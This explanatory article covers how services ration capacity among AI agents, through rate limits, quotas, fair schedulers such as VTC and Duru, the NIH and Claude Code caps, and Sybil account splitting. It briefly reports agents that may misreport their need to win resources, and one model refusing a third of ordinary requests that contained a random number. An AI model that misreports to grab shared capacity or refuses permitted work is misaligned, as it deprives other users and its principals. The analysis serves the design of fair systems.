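# Rationing shared resources among AI agents: rate limits, per-person quotas and proof of personhood

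## Why shared services set limits per user, and what agents change

Demand for many online services can exceed their capacity. A booking system has a fixed number of slots, a website can answer only so many requests a second, and a company that hosts AI models has a limited number of processors. Operators ration such services, usually by limiting how many requests each user can make a minute (a rate limit) or how many bookings each user can make a month. These limits are based on the assumption that one user is roughly one person, with one person's time and patience. AI agents are AI systems that take actions on someone's behalf, such as sending requests to services. They weaken that assumption because one person can run hundreds of them at once. Operators can respond with anything from a simple request counter to proof of personhood, which is evidence that an account belongs to a distinct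 human being.

Suppose a booking service releases 1,000 slots each month to 100 customers, who each want at least ten. An equal split gives everyone ten. But suppose one customer runs 900 agents, the other 99 book for themselves, and the service gives one slot to each person or agent that asks. The customer with the agents gets 900 slots and the others get one each, even though nobody has broken into the service or flooded its server.

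That customer is the principal of the 900 agents, the person or organisation on whose behalf they act. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a framework that the Gradient Institute prepared for Australia's industry department, also attributes an agent's actions ultimately to its principal. An account is the record that a service keeps for a user, and the service usually counts use by account. The difference between a principal and an account matters when the service sets a quota, a cap on the total that one account, credential or person may consume in a period. Suppose the quota is ten slots per account per month. If all 900 agents log in to their principal's one account, they get ten slots between them, which solves the problem. If each agent has its own account, they can book 9,000 slots between them, and the quota is no real restraint. Computer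 scientists call it a Sybil attack when one party poses as many by holding many identities.

Agents make it easy for one person to keep posing as many users. Reid and colleagues note that the same agent specification can run as any number of instances, each with its own context and each behaving as a distinct entity. One person's 900 instances therefore look like 900 unrelated users to the service.

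### Why a loyal agent does not hold back

An agent that works for one customer has no reason to stop at ten slots, because any slot it leaves free goes to somebody else. Reid and colleagues give the example of a pool of API credits that an organisation shares among a team of agents and refills daily. Each agent does best by using the API whenever that advances its own task, so together they exhaust the pool well before the refill, and the agents that used little stall along with the rest. People also cause this tragedy of the commons, but a person who books 900 slots has to spend an evening doing it and may have to face the other customers. An agent doesn't have an organisation's standards of conduct unless somebody supplies them, and it faces no real consequences for breaking them.

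Reid and colleagues expect voluntary restraint to fail in repeated interaction, because agents whose principals tell them to take only a fair share are quickly out-extracted by agents without that instruction. Asking agents how badly they need a slot doesn't help much either, since an agent competing for a resource can misreport its need. So whoever runs the shared resource has to set the limit. Older research on fisheries and pastures is fairly encouraging, as communities have kept them going for long periods where they had monitoring, enforceable quotas and graduated sanctions.

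An operator that wants such a quota to hold per person has four questions to settle.

- **What does the service count?** It could count requests, confirmed bookings or hours of use. A cap on requests per minute does nothing about 900 patient agents that each ask once.
- **Who sent the request?** The service sees a network connection and perhaps a login. From these it has to work out which account or which piece of software it is dealing with.
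- **Whom does the sender work for?** The 900 agents might belong to one customer. They might also belong to 900 customers of a travel company, in which case 900 slots is a perfectly fair total.
- **Has the service counted that party already?** A customer who used up ten slots yesterday can return today under a fresh account.

Answering one of these questions well can leave the others unanswered. A service might identify the software that sent a request, and even its owner, yet fail to detect that the owner had ten slots last week under another name.

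### Overload without malice

In several experiments from 2026, agents overloaded the resources they shared even though they were on an equal footing and had no instruction to harm or outdo anyone. This suggests that catching customers who look like cheats, such as the one with 900 agents, would not solve the problem.

Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026), in *Draining the Energy Commons*, put four copies of one model in charge of four electricity users, each with a surplus by day and demand by night. They tested GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini-3.1-flash-lite and Grok-4.3. They told each agent to keep its own supply running. An agent could store energy privately, contribute to a shared reserve, cut its demand or draw on the reserve, but it could not communicate with the others or see what they had withdrawn. The reserve refilled fastest when it was moderately full, so drawing it down too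 far slowed the refill.

The experimenters held demand fixed and varied the refill rate. All three model families kept the reserve healthy when demand was at or below the peak refill, and drained it when demand was higher. With demand 20 per cent above the peak refill, requests over the first twelve rounds averaged 1.21 times what the reserve could replace. By rounds five to seven the reserve had fallen below its most productive level, after which the agents had less energy for themselves. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues calculated that purely self-interested users who discounted future service only mildly (a discount factor of 0.95) would sustain the reserve, whereas the models acted like much more impatient users.

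Customers of the booking service also over-request when slots are scarce, and a cap on withdrawals addresses this directly. There is no risk of long-run collapse, though, because taking too many slots doesn't slow the supply of new ones.

Similarity among agents can cause overload, as impatience can. Two papers on similarity from Neil Johnson's group at George Washington University use a version of the El Farol problem, named after a bar that is worth visiting only when it isn't crowded. In each round, N agents independently decide whether to request one unit of a resource with capacity C. If at most C agents ask, those who asked gain a point and those who held back lose one. If more than C ask, the scores reverse.

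Mori and Johnson (2026), in *Three AI-agents walk into a bar*, ran 43 such games of 30 to 100 rounds, with three or four agents and a capacity of one or two. They told the agents the capacity and the number of agents. They compared the results with a baseline in which each agent asks at random with probability C/N, the capacity divided by the number of agents, so that expected demand equals capacity. With four agents and a capacity of two, each asks with probability one half, and the probability of overload, when three or four ask at once, is 4/16 + 1/16, or 31.25 per cent. The smaller language models (Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-3.5 and Claude 3 Haiku) overloaded the resource in 53.8 per cent of rounds, and the larger ones (Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5) in 72.5 per cent.

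The headline gap between small and large models is the weaker of the two findings. Mori and Johnson varied several things at once across their runs, including the personalities they prompted the agents to adopt, and they say this may confound the comparison. Personality mattered a great deal. In games with three agents and a capacity of one, a population prompted to be cautious overloaded the resource 25 per cent of the time, while a population prompted to be optimistic did so 89 per cent of the time. The finding that both small and large models did worse than coin flips looks more reliable, at least for these models and prompts.

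Their explanation is that similar agents reading the same recent history tend to reach the same conclusion. If each agent asks with probability p, and any two agents' choices have correlation ρ, then total demand A has variance

Var(A) = Np(1 − p)[1 + (N − 1)ρ].

If the agents are independent, ρ is zero and the bracket equals one. Any positive correlation widens the swings in demand around the same average, and when that average equals capacity, wider swings generally cause more overload. Three of the agents also asked for a unit in every round and never got one.

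Johnson (2026), in *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes*, followed this up in March with seven agents on much smaller models: GPT-2 (used twice), GPT-2 Medium, two sizes of Pythia and two of OPT, ranging from 124 million to 410 million parameters. Capacity ran from one to six, with 20 random seeds of 500 rounds each at every capacity. The agents knew neither N nor C. Each model read the recent attendance figures as a string of digits and predicted the next digit, and outside code turned the prediction into a probability q that demand would fit within capacity. The agent then asked for the resource with probability

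pq + (1 − p)(1 − q),

where p is its disposition. An agent with p near one follows its model's forecast and an agent with p near zero does the opposite.

Johnson compared populations of increasing sophistication, from agents that flipped coins to populations that mixed different models, adjusted p after wins and losses, and let agents cluster with others of similar disposition. The coin-flippers overloaded the resource least when C/N was below about one half, but above that ratio the elaborate populations brought overload close to zero. The crossover appeared at about the same ratio with 11 and with 15 agents. The seven agents typically settled into two opposed blocs of three, with one agent in neither, and Johnson attributes the crossover to whether a bloc that moves together fits within the capacity.

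Two features of the design limit what this result shows about intelligence. "Sophistication" here means variety, learning and grouping, and has little to do with how well a model reasons. The experimenter also gave the coin-flippers their probability, C/N, so the "simple" population had the one number the others lacked.

Johnson stresses that the ratio can be known before any agent ships. That is plausible for a hospital ward with seven devices on one wireless channel, but it is not true of a public booking service, where N is the number of agents that turn up and any customer can raise it. When the 900 agents arrive, the ratio of slots to requesters falls from ten to about one, even though no new person wants a booking. A limit per principal would stop one customer from lowering that ratio for everyone else.

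### Capacity that nobody uses

Agents have trouble both limiting their demand and directing it to where there is spare capacity, and a quota addresses only the first problem.

In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity*, Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026) gave each of 16 agents one job to finish within four rounds. Each round, an agent could send its job to service A or service B, or wait. B could process two jobs a round. A was down for two rounds and then came back with room for six, but the status report that all the agents read was two rounds out of date, so it still listed A as unavailable.

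The agents first had to discover that A had recovered. In a controlled version with 12 agents left, those running on GPT-6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5 never tried A in 1,152 decisions under the ordinary instructions, with or without a reminder of the rules. When the instructions included 69 more words explaining that A might recover, and the status report used a more detailed layout, the share choosing A rose to 58 per cent for Luna and 99 per cent for Haiku. With the same added words but a compact layout, it stayed around one per cent.

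Then the agents had to spread out. The experimenters set up a final round with nine jobs left and showed every agent a correct record of a recent success at A. If m agents choose A and b choose B, the number of jobs done is

min(m, 6) + min(b, 2).

Nine agents complete eight jobs if seven send their requests to A and two to B, the smaller service, but only six if they all choose A and leave B idle. Luna, Haiku, GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 sent nearly every request to A and completed about six jobs. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite leaned towards B and completed 4.88 on average. If each agent had independently picked A with a probability of about 0.74, the nine would have averaged 7.40.

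Each agent in this experiment had exactly one job, which amounts to a quota of one, but capacity still went to waste. Giving the agents different inputs helped in two of the models. When each agent also saw a private random number, with no instructions for using it, Sol's average rose from 6.00 to 7.38 and Gemini's from 4.88 to 7.42. In a separate test, Sol did worse when all nine agents got the same number than when they got none. Among the other models, Luna and Haiku still chose A almost unanimously, and Opus refused a third of the requests that contained a number. Ezaki and colleagues suggest that a coordinator with access to all the pending jobs could assign them instead. A booking service would also need this kind of coordination if every agent tried to book Saturday morning while Tuesday had no bookings.

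A quota can even cause waste if its size doesn't suit the jobs. *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which three agents, A, B and C, competed for 20 cheap hours on one graphics processor. Each had to run a six-hour stage and then a four-hour stage, so the three needed 30 hours in all. None could afford to run the second stage at the later, higher price. An agent that had just finished a stage could move another agent to the front of the queue. When this favour was free, A and C tended to trade it, used up exactly 20 hours and shut B out. When each favour carried an $80 fee, their alliance was short-lived. The paper describes only six trials, so this is more an illustration than a measured tendency.

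Giving each agent an equal share would have been worse in one respect under these rules, because all three jobs would have stayed unfinished. A third of the 20 hours is enough for the first stage but not for both.

### From a handful of agents to hundreds

The experiments on shared capacity involved three to 16 agents in simulated settings where the agents could not talk to each other, except in the processor game. The exact percentages would probably change with a different model or prompt. Ezaki and colleagues found that response rates shifted even between batches of identical prompts to the same model. The El Farol games also reward holding back more than real life does, since an agent that holds back during an overload scores as well as one that gets served on a quiet day. A customer who holds back from a full booking system has no booking, so real agents have more reason to keep asking.

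The effect of correlation, on the other hand, gets worse as the number of agents grows, because it enters Mori and Johnson's formula through (N − 1)ρ. A correlation of 0.01 is negligible with four agents, but with the 999 requesters of the booking example it multiplies the variance of demand by about eleven. The correlation among 900 copies of one agent with the same instructions may well be higher than 0.01. However, none of these experiments gave a single principal more than one agent, so they show crowding among equals but don't test what happens to a limit when one party can add agents.

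## How a limit is counted and capacity divided

A service that limits its users has to track their usage by some identifier, usually an account or an API key (a string of characters that a program sends with each request to identify the customer). Engineers call the holder of that identifier a client. The service keeps a running count for each client and uses the counts to decide which requests to refuse and which to serve first.

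### The token bucket

A common rule for counting requests is the token bucket. The service gives each client an imaginary bucket that starts full and holds at most b tokens. It adds r tokens a second and throws away any that don't fit. Each request costs one token. If the bucket has a token, the service takes it and lets the request through. If the bucket is empty, the service refuses the request or makes it wait. (These tokens have nothing to do with the tokens that language models read and write, which come up below.)

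Suppose a booking site sets r = 2 and b = 10, and an agent with a full bucket sends 15 requests at once. The site accepts ten and refuses the other five. Three seconds later the bucket holds six tokens, so the agent can send six more requests. If it then keeps sending requests as fast as it can, the site accepts two a second.

In any stretch of t seconds, a client can get at most b + rt requests through, because it starts with at most b tokens, gains at most rt more, and uses one per request. For the booking site, that is 10 + 2 × 60 = 130 requests in a minute. The refill rate r sets the long-run pace, and b sets how many requests a client can make at once after a quiet spell. People need a fairly generous b because opening one page can trigger a dozen requests, followed by a pause while they read.

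A cruder method counts requests in each clock minute and resets the count to zero when the next minute starts. Under a cap of 120 a minute, a client can send 120 requests in the last second of one minute and another 120 in the first second of the next. The token bucket above would allow at most 14 in those two seconds.

Neither method does much to limit total use. A refill rate of two requests a second allows 172,800 requests a day, which an agent running around the clock can use but a person clicking through a website would not. To limit the total, the service has to add a quota with a longer epoch (the period after which a quota is renewed), such as a week or a month.

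### Sharing what others leave unused

Rate limits and quotas waste capacity when few clients are active. Many companies that host language models cap each client's requests per minute. Sheng, Cao and colleagues (2024) point out in *Fairness in Serving Large Language Models* that this cap holds back a busy client even when the server is otherwise idle.

Suppose a server can do 100 units of work an hour, and three clients want 10, 30 and 80 units. If each has a fixed quota of a third, they get 10, 30 and 33⅓. The remaining 26⅔ units go unused, even though the third client wants them.

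The usual alternative is max-min fairness. The server offers everyone an equal share, lets clients with small demands take what they need, and divides the remainder equally among the others until it runs out. Here the first client takes 10 of its 33⅓ units, which leaves 90 for the other two, or 45 each. The second client takes 30 and the third gets the remaining 60, so no capacity is idle. An allocation is max-min fair if the only way to give any client more is to take from one that has the same amount or less.

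Under this rule, a client gains nothing by exaggerating its demand. The third client gets 60 units whether it asks for 80 or 800. If the second client claims to want 80, it gets 45 but can use only 30. Splitting capacity in proportion to demand would be much easier to exploit, since the third client would get about 67 units by asking for 80 and about 95 by asking for 800.

A scheduler is work-conserving if it never leaves the server idle while requests are waiting. A work-conserving scheduler that also follows max-min fairness does what a rate limit is supposed to do, because a client that floods the server only makes its own queue longer. Sheng and colleagues add that such a client still gets its fair share, and only its excess requests wait.

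Fixed quotas still make sense when capacity can't be reclaimed after it is given away. A booking service that gives away a customer's unused slots on the 20th of the month can't return them on the 25th, whereas a processor can use an idle second for another client and return to the first a moment later. Fixed quotas also make sense when the operator wants some capacity left unused, as it might when the scarce resource is human reviewers' time.

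### The Virtual Token Counter

Dividing a language-model server fairly is harder because requests differ so much in the computing time they need. A model handles text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. It can process all of a prompt's tokens in parallel but must produce its answer one token at a time, so an output token normally takes more computing time than an input token. The length of the answer is also unknown until the model finishes it, whereas older fair schedulers for computer networks were designed for packets of known length.

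Sheng and colleagues' solution, the Virtual Token Counter (VTC), counts each client's usage as the server processes requests in batches.

1. The server keeps a counter for each client, starting at zero.
2. When it has memory free for more requests, it looks at the clients with requests waiting, picks the one with the lowest counter and takes that client's oldest request. It immediately adds a weight w_p to the client's counter for every input token. It repeats this until the next request doesn't fit.
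3. Whenever the model produces an output token for a client, the server adds a larger weight, w_q, to that client's counter.
4. When a client that had nothing waiting sends a new request, the server raises its counter to the lowest counter among the clients already waiting, unless it is higher than that anyway. If nobody is waiting, the server uses the counter of the client that left the queue last.

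In their experiments, Sheng and colleagues gave input tokens a weight of w_p = 1 and output tokens a weight of w_q = 2, following OpenAI's prices at the time. A request with 64 input and 512 output tokens therefore counts as 64 + 2 × 512 = 1,088, while one with 512 input and 64 output tokens counts as 640, although both total 576 tokens.

Step 4 deals with clients that return after a break. Suppose one client has worked all morning and its counter stands at 50,000, while another has been idle since its counter reached 2,000. Without step 4, the busy client would have to wait until the returning one had used 48,000 units. With step 4, the two have equal priority when the idle client returns. VTC therefore doesn't let clients save up unused service, as a token bucket does up to b.

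The paper proves that if two clients both have requests waiting throughout some period, the service they receive in that period differs by at most

2 × max(w_p × L, w_q × M),

where L is the longest permitted input and M is the number of tokens that fit in a running batch. In the main experiments M was 10,000, which gives a bound of 40,000 weighted tokens, or about 52 requests with 256 input and 256 output tokens each. That sounds like a lot, but it is the same after a minute as after a month. Some gap is unavoidable, because the server may fill its memory with one client's requests before it learns how long the answers will be. Sheng and colleagues show that no work-conserving scheduler can guarantee a gap below w_q × M (here 20,000) unless it interrupts requests that are already running.

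They tested VTC on ten minutes of traffic built from the logs of Chatbot Arena, a public site for comparing language models. The traffic had 27 clients and 210 requests a minute, and the server ran the small model Llama-2-7b on one graphics processor. The gap in the table is the sum of each client's shortfall from the best-served client, excluding service the client never requested.

| Method | Largest gap | Average gap | Tokens per second |
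|---|---|---|---|
| First come, first served | 760 | 434 | 777 |
| Lowest counter first, without step 4 | 750 | 324 | 778 |
| VTC | 368 | 252 | 779 |
| Cap of 5 requests a minute | 144 | 84 | 340 |
| Cap of 20 requests a minute | 447 | 196 | 694 |
| Cap of 30 requests a minute | 694 | 309 | 747 |

The cap of five requests a minute left much smaller gaps than VTC, but it refused so many requests that the server did less than half the work. A looser cap restores throughput, but the gaps widen again. A better argument for VTC than equality alone is that it roughly halved the largest gap under first come, first served without reducing throughput.

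The model and processor in this test are old now, but researchers still measure new schedulers against VTC, and some have changed what the counter measures. The scheduler in *Locality-aware Fair Scheduling in LLM Serving* (2025) also accounts for whether the server has already processed the beginning of a prompt and can reuse the result. It reached up to 2.87 times the throughput of fair schedulers such as VTC. *Equinox* (2025) replaces the single token count with two counters, one for the user's experience and one for hardware use, on the grounds that these can conflict.

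### Scheduling whole tasks

An agent's task is a chain of model calls with work in between, such as running code or fetching a web page. *SAGA* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) puts the number of calls at 10 to 100 per task. Each call has to wait for the one before, so a delay of two seconds per call adds more than three minutes to a task with 100 calls. The principal wants the whole task finished, and treating each call fairly doesn't guarantee that.

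Running tasks one at a time may be better than splitting a server's capacity equally between them. Suppose two agents submit tasks at the same moment, and the tasks would take four and six hours if run alone. If they share the server equally, the short task finishes after eight hours and the long one after ten. If the server runs the short task first, that task finishes after four hours instead of eight, and the long one still finishes after ten.

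Yang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Justitia*, built a scheduler on this idea. It works out the order in which the agents would finish under equal sharing, and then serves them in that order, each with as much of the server as it can use. To do this it needs an estimate of each agent's cost. Yang and colleagues measure cost by memory, which they found to be the usual bottleneck. A call with p input tokens and d output tokens occupies a little more memory with every token it writes, so its cost over time is about

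pd + d²/2.

Adding this up over all of an agent's calls gives its total, C. The server also runs a virtual clock that advances at the rate M/N, where M is now the server's total memory for this purpose and N is the number of agents that would be active under equal sharing. An agent that arrives when the clock reads V gets the finish number V + C, and the agent with the lowest finish number goes first. New arrivals slow the clock for all agents equally, so they never change the order of the agents already there. A large task can't wait forever, because the clock keeps advancing and eventually every newcomer gets a higher number. Serving the shortest task first lacks this protection. When Yang and colleagues kept sending small tasks to a server that used that rule and had one large task, the large one fell further and further behind.

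In a test with 300 agents, Justitia cut the average completion time by 57.5 per cent compared with VTC, and 92 per cent of the agents finished no later than under VTC. The worst-hit agent took 26 per cent longer. The estimates of each agent's resource use were off by 53 per cent on average, but this seems to matter less than one might expect. When the experimenters multiplied or divided the true resource use by random factors of up to three, the average completion time rose by only 9.5 per cent.

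Lee, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Fair Resource Sharing in Agentic LLM Serving*, avoid predictions altogether. Their scheduler, Duru, tracks how far each agent has fallen behind an equal share. If the agent's entitlement stays constant, the measure is

U = ρT / T_alone,

where T is the time the agent has spent with a request waiting or running, T_alone is the time the same work would have taken on an empty server, and ρ is the fraction of full speed that an equal split would have given it. Suppose two agents share one processor, so that ρ is one half, and one of them takes 30 minutes over work that needs ten minutes alone. Its U is 0.5 × 30/10 = 1.5. With an equal share it would have finished in 20 minutes and had a U of 1. The measure therefore separates unfair treatment from mere crowding, which slows everyone down.

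Duru serves the agents with the highest U first. If memory is too full to admit an agent with a U of 1 or more, Duru pauses others to make room. This corrects a side effect of a technique for making servers more efficient, which keeps an agent's intermediate results in memory while it waits for a web page. The agent can then resume quickly, but other agents may have no room in the meantime. In one test by Lee and colleagues with 100 agents, keeping these results helped the typical agent, lowering the median U from 1.4 to 1.0, but hurt the worst-served agents, raising the 99th percentile from 6.6 to 10.7.

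Lee and colleagues ran Duru in 15 combinations of model, workload and hardware. The 99th percentile of U fell by a geometric mean of 44.4 per cent, and throughput was between 91.8 and 127.4 per cent of the baseline's. Fairness got worse in one combination, and they attribute this to long prompts slowing down whatever ran alongside them. *Token Latency Fairness* (2026) describes a system that limits how much later each token may arrive than it would on an unshared server, which is almost the opposite of judging fairness over a whole task.

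### Equal shares, need, lotteries and prices

The size of each share is a separate choice from the scheduling method. An equal split is the usual default because it requires only a count of the claimants, though somebody still has to decide what counts as one claimant. Duru gives an equal share to each root agent, the agent that starts a task and may launch helpers. If four tasks share eight processors, each task is entitled to two processors' worth of work. A task with ten agents has to divide that among all ten, so each runs at a fifth of full speed, and launching 90 more would only make each of them slower. VTC also allows unequal shares, which the operator sets by giving each client a weight and dividing the client's charges by it. A client with twice the weight then gets twice the service when both are busy.

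Guo and colleagues' SAGA, another scheduler for whole agent tasks, divides capacity by need, giving each customer a share in proportion to the urgency of its unfinished work. It measures urgency by dividing each task's remaining work by the time left until its deadline, then adding up the results for each customer. A customer with one task that needs 10 more minutes of processor time and is due in 20 minutes scores 0.5. A customer with three such tasks scores 1.5 and gets three times the capacity.

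This suits a company whose teams share one cluster and don't want to cheat each other. On a 64-processor cluster, SAGA finished tasks 1.64 times as fast as a widely used alternative, and 99.2 per cent of tasks met their deadlines with several customers competing. Its peak throughput was about 30 per cent lower than that of a scheduler designed for high volume. The formula would be easy to exploit among strangers, because a customer can raise its score by claiming an earlier deadline or starting more tasks, and an agent can do both in seconds. Guo and colleagues didn't test this, since they set each deadline themselves, at 1.5 times the expected duration.

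A lottery makes sense when an equal share would be too small to use, as in the processor experiment that Huang and colleagues described. A lottery there for two ten-hour blocks would have given each agent a two-in-three chance and allowed two of the three tasks to be finished. A booking service with 1,000 slots and 5,000 customers has the same problem, because nobody can use a fifth of a slot. With a lottery, the operator also doesn't have to judge anyone's need, and a fast agent loses the advantage it has over a person when the service takes bookings in order of arrival, but a customer can still enter under several names.

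Capacity on model servers is most commonly divided by price. Lee and colleagues surveyed providers' service tiers, which range from dedicated processors and reserved capacity, through priority and standard service, to discounted tiers where work may run slowly or in bulk later. Someone whose agents can work overnight chooses the cheap tier and leaves the fast one for others, and anyone who exaggerates their urgency pays more. But what people will pay depends on how much money they have as well as how much they need the service, so price is a poor way to ration a public service such as medical appointments.

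### Two caps in force

Because of AI, the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds medical research, limited each principal investigator (the scientist who leads a project) to six applications per calendar year, starting with the receipt date of September 25, 2025. In the notice announcing the limit, NIH (2025) reported evidence that AI tools had enabled investigators to submit more than 40 distinct applications in a single round. In *Apply Responsibly* (2025), an explanation for researchers, NIH gave fairness and the strain on its review process as reasons.

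The same notice bars applications that AI has substantially developed, and NIH uses detection software to find them. The cap doesn't depend on that software, because a seventh application exceeds the limit whether a person or an AI wrote it.

Even such a simple limit needs detailed counting rules. Wake Forest CTSI's *Research Administration Network Update* (2026), a bulletin for research administrators, sets out several. New applications, renewals, resubmissions and revisions all count, but administrative supplements don't. NIH counts an application after it passes an administrative check and before it goes to peer review, so one rejected at that check doesn't count towards the six. An application that the investigator withdraws after peer review still counts, presumably because the reviewers have already done the work. According to University of Maryland, Baltimore's *NOT-OD-25-132*, an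 application counts towards the year in which the advisory council is due to consider it, which may not be the year of submission.

The cap's effect on reviewers' workload is hard to judge. NIH expected it to affect "a relatively small number" of investigators and gave no figure in the notice. Someone who used to send 40 applications in one round can now send six in a year, which removes at least 34 reviews, but the total depends on how many such people there were. If there were few, the main benefit is that their number can't grow as AI tools spread.

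A count of applications also treats a small project and a huge one alike, much as a cap on requests treats a one-line question and a long document alike. NIH met a similar objection when it proposed a separate cap on how many research grants an investigator may hold at once. One of the three main issues in the responses was whether limiting the number of grants is the right way to distribute the money, according to NIH's *What We Heard From You Regarding the Proposed Cap* (2026).

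Claude Code, the coding agent from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, already had a usage limit that reset every five hours. In an email to subscribers, *Claude Code weekly rate limits*, Anthropic announced that it would add a weekly limit from August 28, 2025. The company said it was doing so because some customers were sharing accounts or reselling access, and others were running Claude in the background day and night. Tom's Guide's *Anthropic is putting a limit on a Claude AI feature* (2025) quotes the company's example of one user who consumed "tens of thousands in model usage" on a $200-a-month plan. Anthropic expected the weekly limit to affect fewer than 5 per cent of subscribers.

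VentureBeat reported that most customers on the top plan could expect 240 to 480 hours a week of Sonnet 4, then the company's mid-range model, and 24 to 40 hours of the more powerful Opus 4. If an hour here means an hour of one agent's running time, a single Sonnet agent could run for all 168 hours of the week without reaching the limit. Only someone running several agents, or several people sharing one account, would run out. A single Opus agent running nonstop would use up its allowance in less than two days.

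The short limit caps bursts of use and the long one caps sustained use, like b and r in the token bucket. From May 13 to July 19, 2026, Anthropic raised the weekly limit by half on most paid plans and left the five-hour limit alone, so subscribers on those plans could do more in a week but no more in any five-hour window (*Claude Code May–July 2026 weekly limits promotion*, 2026).

NIH and Anthropic both set their caps well above what most people use and rely on most people staying below them. Anthropic would probably run short if every subscriber used the full weekly allowance. This approach is reasonable while heavy users are rare. As agents make it easy for anyone to use the whole allowance, the operator has to lower the cap, add capacity or switch to a scheduler that divides the available capacity, as max-min fairness does.

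### Fair among labels

Token buckets, schedulers and caps all treat clients fairly relative to each other, and a client is only a label. For example, Sheng and colleagues tested VTC on logs of real requests to 27 language models. They treated each model as a client, and the algorithm worked just as it would have for 27 customers.

The labels differ in how closely they track people. Duru's equal shares go to root agents, so a person can't get more by giving one task many helpers but can by starting many tasks. Anthropic's limits apply to accounts, which several people can share, as Anthropic has complained. NIH's label, a named investigator, is the closest to a person. Still, UC Davis' *NIH Update* advises researchers who are likely to reach the limit to consider carefully whom they list as an investigator on each proposal. Such planning is legitimate, but a laboratory with several eligible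 scientists can draw on several quotas.

Extra labels hurt the other clients even if the scheduler works perfectly. Sheng and colleagues proved that when a client with nothing waiting or running sends a request to a VTC server, the server starts on it within

2(n − 1) × max(w_p × L, w_q × M) / a,

where n is the number of clients and a is the lowest rate at which the server works. The limit doesn't depend on how many requests the other clients send, which is what protects a modest user from a greedy one. It does depend on how many clients there are. With 100 customers, n − 1 is 99. If one of them appears as 900 clients, it is 998, and the longest wait that the server can rule out for everyone else becomes about ten times as long.

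## Why splitting into many accounts defeats a limit

A service that divides its capacity equally among accounts gives a principal with m accounts m shares. If n principals use the service and the other n − 1 have one account each, the splitter's share is

m / (n − 1 + m).

With n = 100, one account gets 1 per cent of the capacity, ten get about 9 per cent, 100 get about 50 per cent and 900 get about 90 per cent. Each new account adds less than the one before, because it also takes capacity from the splitter's existing accounts. By contrast, if a fixed quota lets each account consume q per epoch, m accounts may consume mq, so each new account adds the same amount until the service runs out of capacity.

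### When another account pays for itself

Under a fixed quota, a principal gains from opening another account as long as

v > c + pL,

where v is the value of another q, c is the cost of another identity, p is the probability that the operator detects it, and L is what the principal then loses.

Suppose a slot is worth $10, the quota is ten slots a month, and an account costs $1. Each extra account then gets $100 worth of slots for $1, and 100 accounts can take all 1,000 of the booking service's slots. Detection may reduce this gain only slightly. If the operator has a 5 per cent chance of catching each extra account before it books anything, and closes only the account it catches, an extra account still gets $95 worth of slots on average.

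An operator deters splitting far better if catching one account lets it find and close all the others than if it catches accounts singly. A principal with 19 accounts has quotas worth $1,900, so a further 5 per cent risk of losing them costs $95 on average. A twentieth account would bring in the same amount, so the principal does best to stop at 19.

In *Quantifying resistance to the Sybil attack*, Margolin and Levine (2008) state that a Sybil attack is worthwhile only if the value of the attacker's goal, divided by the cost of identities, exceeds a critical value that depends on the application. They argue that even an attack nobody can prevent can be too expensive to be worthwhile, and they propose a recurring fee as a deterrent.

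When slots are divided equally among accounts, the gain from another account also depends on how many accounts everyone else has. Suppose there are 1,000 slots, with slots and accounts priced as before. A lone splitter facing 99 single accounts would stop at 896, because the next account would bring in slightly less than the $1 it costs. But the other 99 customers have the same incentive to split, and if they all do, nobody gains by changing their number of accounts once everyone has 99. Each customer then gets ten slots worth $100 in total, the same as if nobody had split, but has spent $99 on accounts. A customer who kept one account while the others had 99 each would get about a tenth of a slot.

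Raising the price of an account to $10 reduces the number of accounts to about ten per customer, but each customer still spends about $99. Customers stop splitting only when an account costs about $98, nearly as much as an honest share is worth. A small charge per account can therefore make a service less crowded but more expensive, without making it fairer.

### Why an operator can't simply test for duplicates

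*The Sybil Attack* (Douceur, 2002) argues that it is practically impossible on a large scale to work out which accounts belong to the same party by testing the parties, unless a trusted authority vouches for each identity. The paper is about peer-to-peer systems, in which strangers' computers share work without a central operator. A participant can test newcomers directly or take the word of participants it has already accepted.

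A direct test of whether accounts belong to different parties has to require something that one party couldn't do twice at once, such as solving a hard puzzle within a time limit. Douceur showed that a party with ρ times the resources of the weakest legitimate participant can pass as ρ participants. If an old phone has to be able to solve the puzzle, an attacker with a server 500 times as fast can hold 500 identities. If the tests take place at different times, even the weakest attacker can hold any number of identities, because it can use the same processor for each test in turn.

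Vouching has a similar weakness. If q accepted participants can admit a newcomer by vouching for it, then q dishonest participants can admit as many false identities as they like. A smaller group can do the same if it has the resources to pose as q participants. If q is ten and 1,000 honest participants test newcomers at different times, even one attacker with few resources can show a different identity to each group of ten and get 100 identities admitted.

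Resisting the attack without an authority would therefore require three conditions:

- All parties have nearly identical resources.
- All participants test all identities at the same time, across the whole system.
- The number of vouchers needed to admit an identity exceeds the number of dishonest or faulty participants in the system.

Douceur thought that designers of a large system could not justifiably assume these conditions or achieve them in practice. A public booking service doesn't come close to meeting the first two, since people sign up on any device and any day.

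The service does have a central operator, but the operator doesn't learn who its customers are just by running a website. It usually has to rely on an outside authority to identify them, and Douceur defines such authorities broadly. A system that identifies computers by their network addresses relies on whoever allocates the addresses, and a system that uses keys built into hardware relies on the company behind the keys. Changes made for unrelated reasons can also weaken an authority. Douceur gives the example of a proposed privacy feature for internet addresses that would have undone much of the central allocation on which one storage system depended.

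### The same fault in internet traffic

Internet engineers faced this problem long before AI agents. When several data transfers compete for a congested link, widely used protocols aim to give each transfer, called a flow, roughly the same rate. In *Flow Rate Fairness* (2007), Briscoe attacked this goal, arguing that fairness is owed to people and organisations, not to transfers between applications. He compared it to calling food rations fair because all the boxes are the same size, regardless of how many boxes each person gets or how often. Users could gain by opening more flows and keeping them open longer, and he reported that file-sharing programs already did both.

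Suppose two users want to send 200 and 300 kilobits a second over a link that carries 450. If each user has one flow, max-min fairness gives them 200 and 250. If the heavier user splits the traffic into three flows of 100, the equal share among the four flows is 112.5, so each of the three gets its full 100 and the other user is left with 150. Users can therefore gain under max-min fairness by splitting their demand, although they gain nothing by exaggerating it.

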